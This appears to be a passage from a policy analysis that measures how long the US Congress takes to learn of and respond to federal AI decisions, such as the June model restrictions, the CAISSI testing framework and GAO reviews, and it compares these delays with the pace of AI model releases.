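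In all these cases insiders knew first, then reporters, and then legislators, who learned most of what they knew from the reporters. The companies were among the insiders for both the framework and the June restrictions. This is roughly how fire alarm oversight is meant to work, except that the alarm came from anonymous officials and journalists rather than people harmed by the decision.

### The parts of the delay

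The delay before a legislature gets its information has three parts:

delay = time to notice + time to request + time to answer

The time to notice runs from the agency's decision, or the first use of an AI system, until someone in the legislature hears of it. The time to request runs from then until a member or committee asks about it. The time to answer runs from the request until the legislature has the facts it asked for. To calculate how long a problem continues, we must also add the time the agency takes to change its conduct after answering.

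| | Clearview searches | June restrictions | Testing framework | CAISSI's new managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use or decision | Unknown, before January 2020 | 12 June 2026 | 31 July 2026 | About April 2026 |
| First public disclosure | 18 January 2020 | Within hours | 3 August | 12 October |
| First request by a member of Congress | 23 January 2020, to the company | 3 August | By early October | None known |
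| First substantial answer | June 2021, from GAO | None known | None known | None known |
| Published review | June 2021 and September 2023 | None | None | None |
| Change in conduct | September 2023 at DHS | 30 June, before the request | None known | None known |

For the June restrictions, the time to notice was almost zero and the time to request was 52 days. At the FBI's average response time of 75 days, an answer would have reached the senators on 17 October, a total delay of 127 days. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

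The CAISSI arrangement went unnoticed for about six months. A subpoena would not have shortened this, because a committee cannot demand records about an arrangement it has never heard of. From January 2027, the new Democratic chairs will be able to press for faster answers. But they will notice secret decisions no sooner than they did as ranking members unless employees or journalists tell them, or the law requires the agency to report.

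### How the instruments compare

The available durations come from different agencies and subjects, so they support only rough comparisons between letters, hearings, audits and reports.

| Instrument | Time to notice and request | Time to answer | Time to change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 52 days for the June restrictions | 75 days on average at the FBI; 49 to 523 days for some priority letters at the Justice Department | No figure for an AI regulator |
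| Hearing | About a month from an audit report to a hearing on tyre safety; no general figure | The same day, if the official attends and answers | Several years for improper payments |
| GAO review | No figure for the wait before work starts | 18 months for AI purchases; almost two years for the IRS | Agencies had carried out 4 of 35 AI recommendations after 19 months |
| Inspector general's audit | No general figure | About two years for the highway safety agency's investigations | About six years to clear the Transportation Department's list at its recent pace |
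| Standing report | None, if the law covers the event | Five days for a serious driverless car crash, to the regulator; a year or more for some AI inventory entries | No figure |

Any total for letters or GAO reviews is too low by an unknown amount, because each row is missing a figure.

Hearings look fastest because the table counts time only from the start of the hearing. Before that, a committee must find a date, negotiate with the department and prepare its questions. At the hearing, the official can also promise to answer later in writing, which takes as long as a reply to a letter.

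Delays vary most for standing reports, because the law that creates each report largely determines its delay. With the other four instruments, much of the delay depends on how hard someone pushes and how much the agency resists.

### How much of the present an old review shows

GAO's review of AI purchases shows how such delays leave information out of date. GAO picked its civilian examples partly from the government-wide inventory of December 2024, the most complete list when the work began. By the time GAO published the report on 13 April 2026, that list was 16 months old, and the White House published its successor the next day.

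To estimate how far the old list had fallen behind, start with the growth in reported uses. Eleven agencies reported 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, an increase by a factor of 1.94. If the number kept growing at that rate and agencies retired nothing, the share of current uses that a list of age m months would include is:

share = 1 ÷ 1.94^(m/12)

For m = 16, the number of uses has grown by a factor of about 2.42 (1.94^1.33), so the old list would include about 41 per cent of current uses (1/2.42). On the same assumptions, information delayed by the FBI's average reply time would still cover most of what agencies were doing, while information two years old would cover about a quarter.

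| Age of the information | Share of current uses it would include |
|---|---|
| 75 days | 87% |
| 8 months | 64% |
| 16 months | 41% |
| 24 months | 27% |

The latest inventory, which lists 3,611 uses for 2025, provides a check on the assumed annual growth factor of 1.94. One press count found 1,757 uses the year before, which gives a factor of 2.06, while Brookings' figures give 1.69. The assumed factor falls between the two. Over 16 months, the higher factor gives a share of 38 per cent and the lower one gives 50 per cent.

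Some of this growth came only from fuller reporting, as at NASA. Brookings' figures imply that the total without NASA grew by a factor of about 1.51, so a 16-month-old list would still include 58 per cent of current uses. Other agencies have probably also listed older systems for the first time, so the estimate of 41 per cent may well be too low.

Retired systems have the opposite effect. By February 2026, the Federal Emergency Management Agency had stopped using two of GAO's 13 examples. If the same share of all the listed uses had ended, the 41 per cent would fall to about 35 per cent. The 13 were not a random sample, so this indicates only the direction of the error.

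When GAO published its review, the starting list probably covered between a third and three-fifths of what agencies reported using. GAO wrote that federal use "more than doubled" between 2023 and 2024, which would make the share slightly smaller than 41 per cent. The auditors also added newer information from interviews and news reports. But none of the 44 contracts and agreements they examined was newer than February 2025, so even the most recent was 14 months old.

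The calculation weights every use in an inventory equally, so an assistant that drafts emails counts as much as a system that helps the FBI decide which threats to look at first. If the most sensitive systems are also the newest, an old inventory leaves out more of what Congress needs to know than the percentages suggest.

### Delays and model releases

For the agencies that regulate AI, model releases are a better measure of how late information arrives than inventories are. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in use by 12 June 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, was released on 9 November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That was 150 days after the Commerce Department's order. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, less than five months later.

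The senators' answer, which took 127 days, would have reached them about three weeks before the release of Fable 5.2. A reply that took 523 days, like the slowest of the Justice Department's priority letters, would have arrived in January 2028. GAO's 18-month audit lasted more than three times as long as the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The GAO report cites an estimate from Stanford researchers that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grew about twelvefold during the audit.

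Questions about an old model can still be useful after a new one is released. Businesses may keep using the older model for months, and its successor may share its faults. If CAISSI used a poor test for one model, it may well use the same test for the next. Two intervals in one year are also too few to establish a normal pace.

The 30-day review period is a stricter standard. A committee that wanted to question a test before the developer released the model to its partners would have to notice the test, ask about it and get an answer within those 30 days. None of the measured letters, reviews or audits is that fast. A hearing could be that fast in an emergency, but the committee would need to know that the test was happening. Only a notice that the agency must send within a few days would reliably reach Congress in time.

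### Faults that outlast any model

A slow review can still be useful if it finds faults in the institution, such as missing staff, poor records or unclear duties, because these last much longer than any model. Congress can learn that CAISI has too few engineers without knowing how it tested one model in June.

The formula implies that a review can help to correct a fault only if the fault lasts longer than the delay plus the time the agency needs to change. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, which is too short for every instrument in the table except a very quick hearing or notice. The weaknesses in the facial recognition case lasted more than long enough. GAO found in 2021 that agencies did not keep track of their staff's searches, and in 2023 that most still did not require training. Its information was more than a year old both times, but the weaknesses were still there.

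The purchasing review also passes, because its recommendation was still right on the day it came out, even though the inventory behind the review was badly out of date. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI. A year later, officials at four agencies told GAO they were not prepared to do so, because their policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons.

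Duties under Executive Order 14409 stayed unclear for months. In July the Congressional Research Service warned that the order did not settle which organisations should do the technical work, such as developing the tests, or what resources they would have. In August the senators asked which officials were responsible for evaluating models. In October a White House official was still talking about coordination problems. The question stayed open through several model releases, so an auditor who had started on it in June would still have had something to examine in December.

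But institutions can also change quickly. In April CAISSI's director was hired and then dismissed within days. The replacement resigned a few months later, and since then the head of its parent institute has been acting director, ABC News reported. The centre also got a new name and, it seems, new managers at the White House. If GAO had begun an 18-month review in April 2026, its report would appear in October 2027. The findings on the budget and the shortage of experts might still hold, but the description of who runs the centre could be several changes out of date.

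Auditors have more time to find a weakness that outlasts every model, but it may also outlast every review because nobody has the money or the will to repair it. The highway safety agency's record-keeping stayed poor through more than a decade of audits. In CAISI's case, the October letter that the Senate Commerce Committee announced, from Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, has already told the White House to make sure that the centre has the budget and expertise it needs. Another review that reached the same conclusion would add little unless it also established how much money the centre needs, and for which tests.

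The argument therefore holds for staffing, training and records, but not for individual decisions. Congress could still learn from a GAO review in 2028 whether the Commerce Department had the legal power to restrict Fable 5, which would matter if the department wanted to use that power again. But the review could not restore the 18 days that users lost, or stop the release of a model that CAISSI had tested badly.
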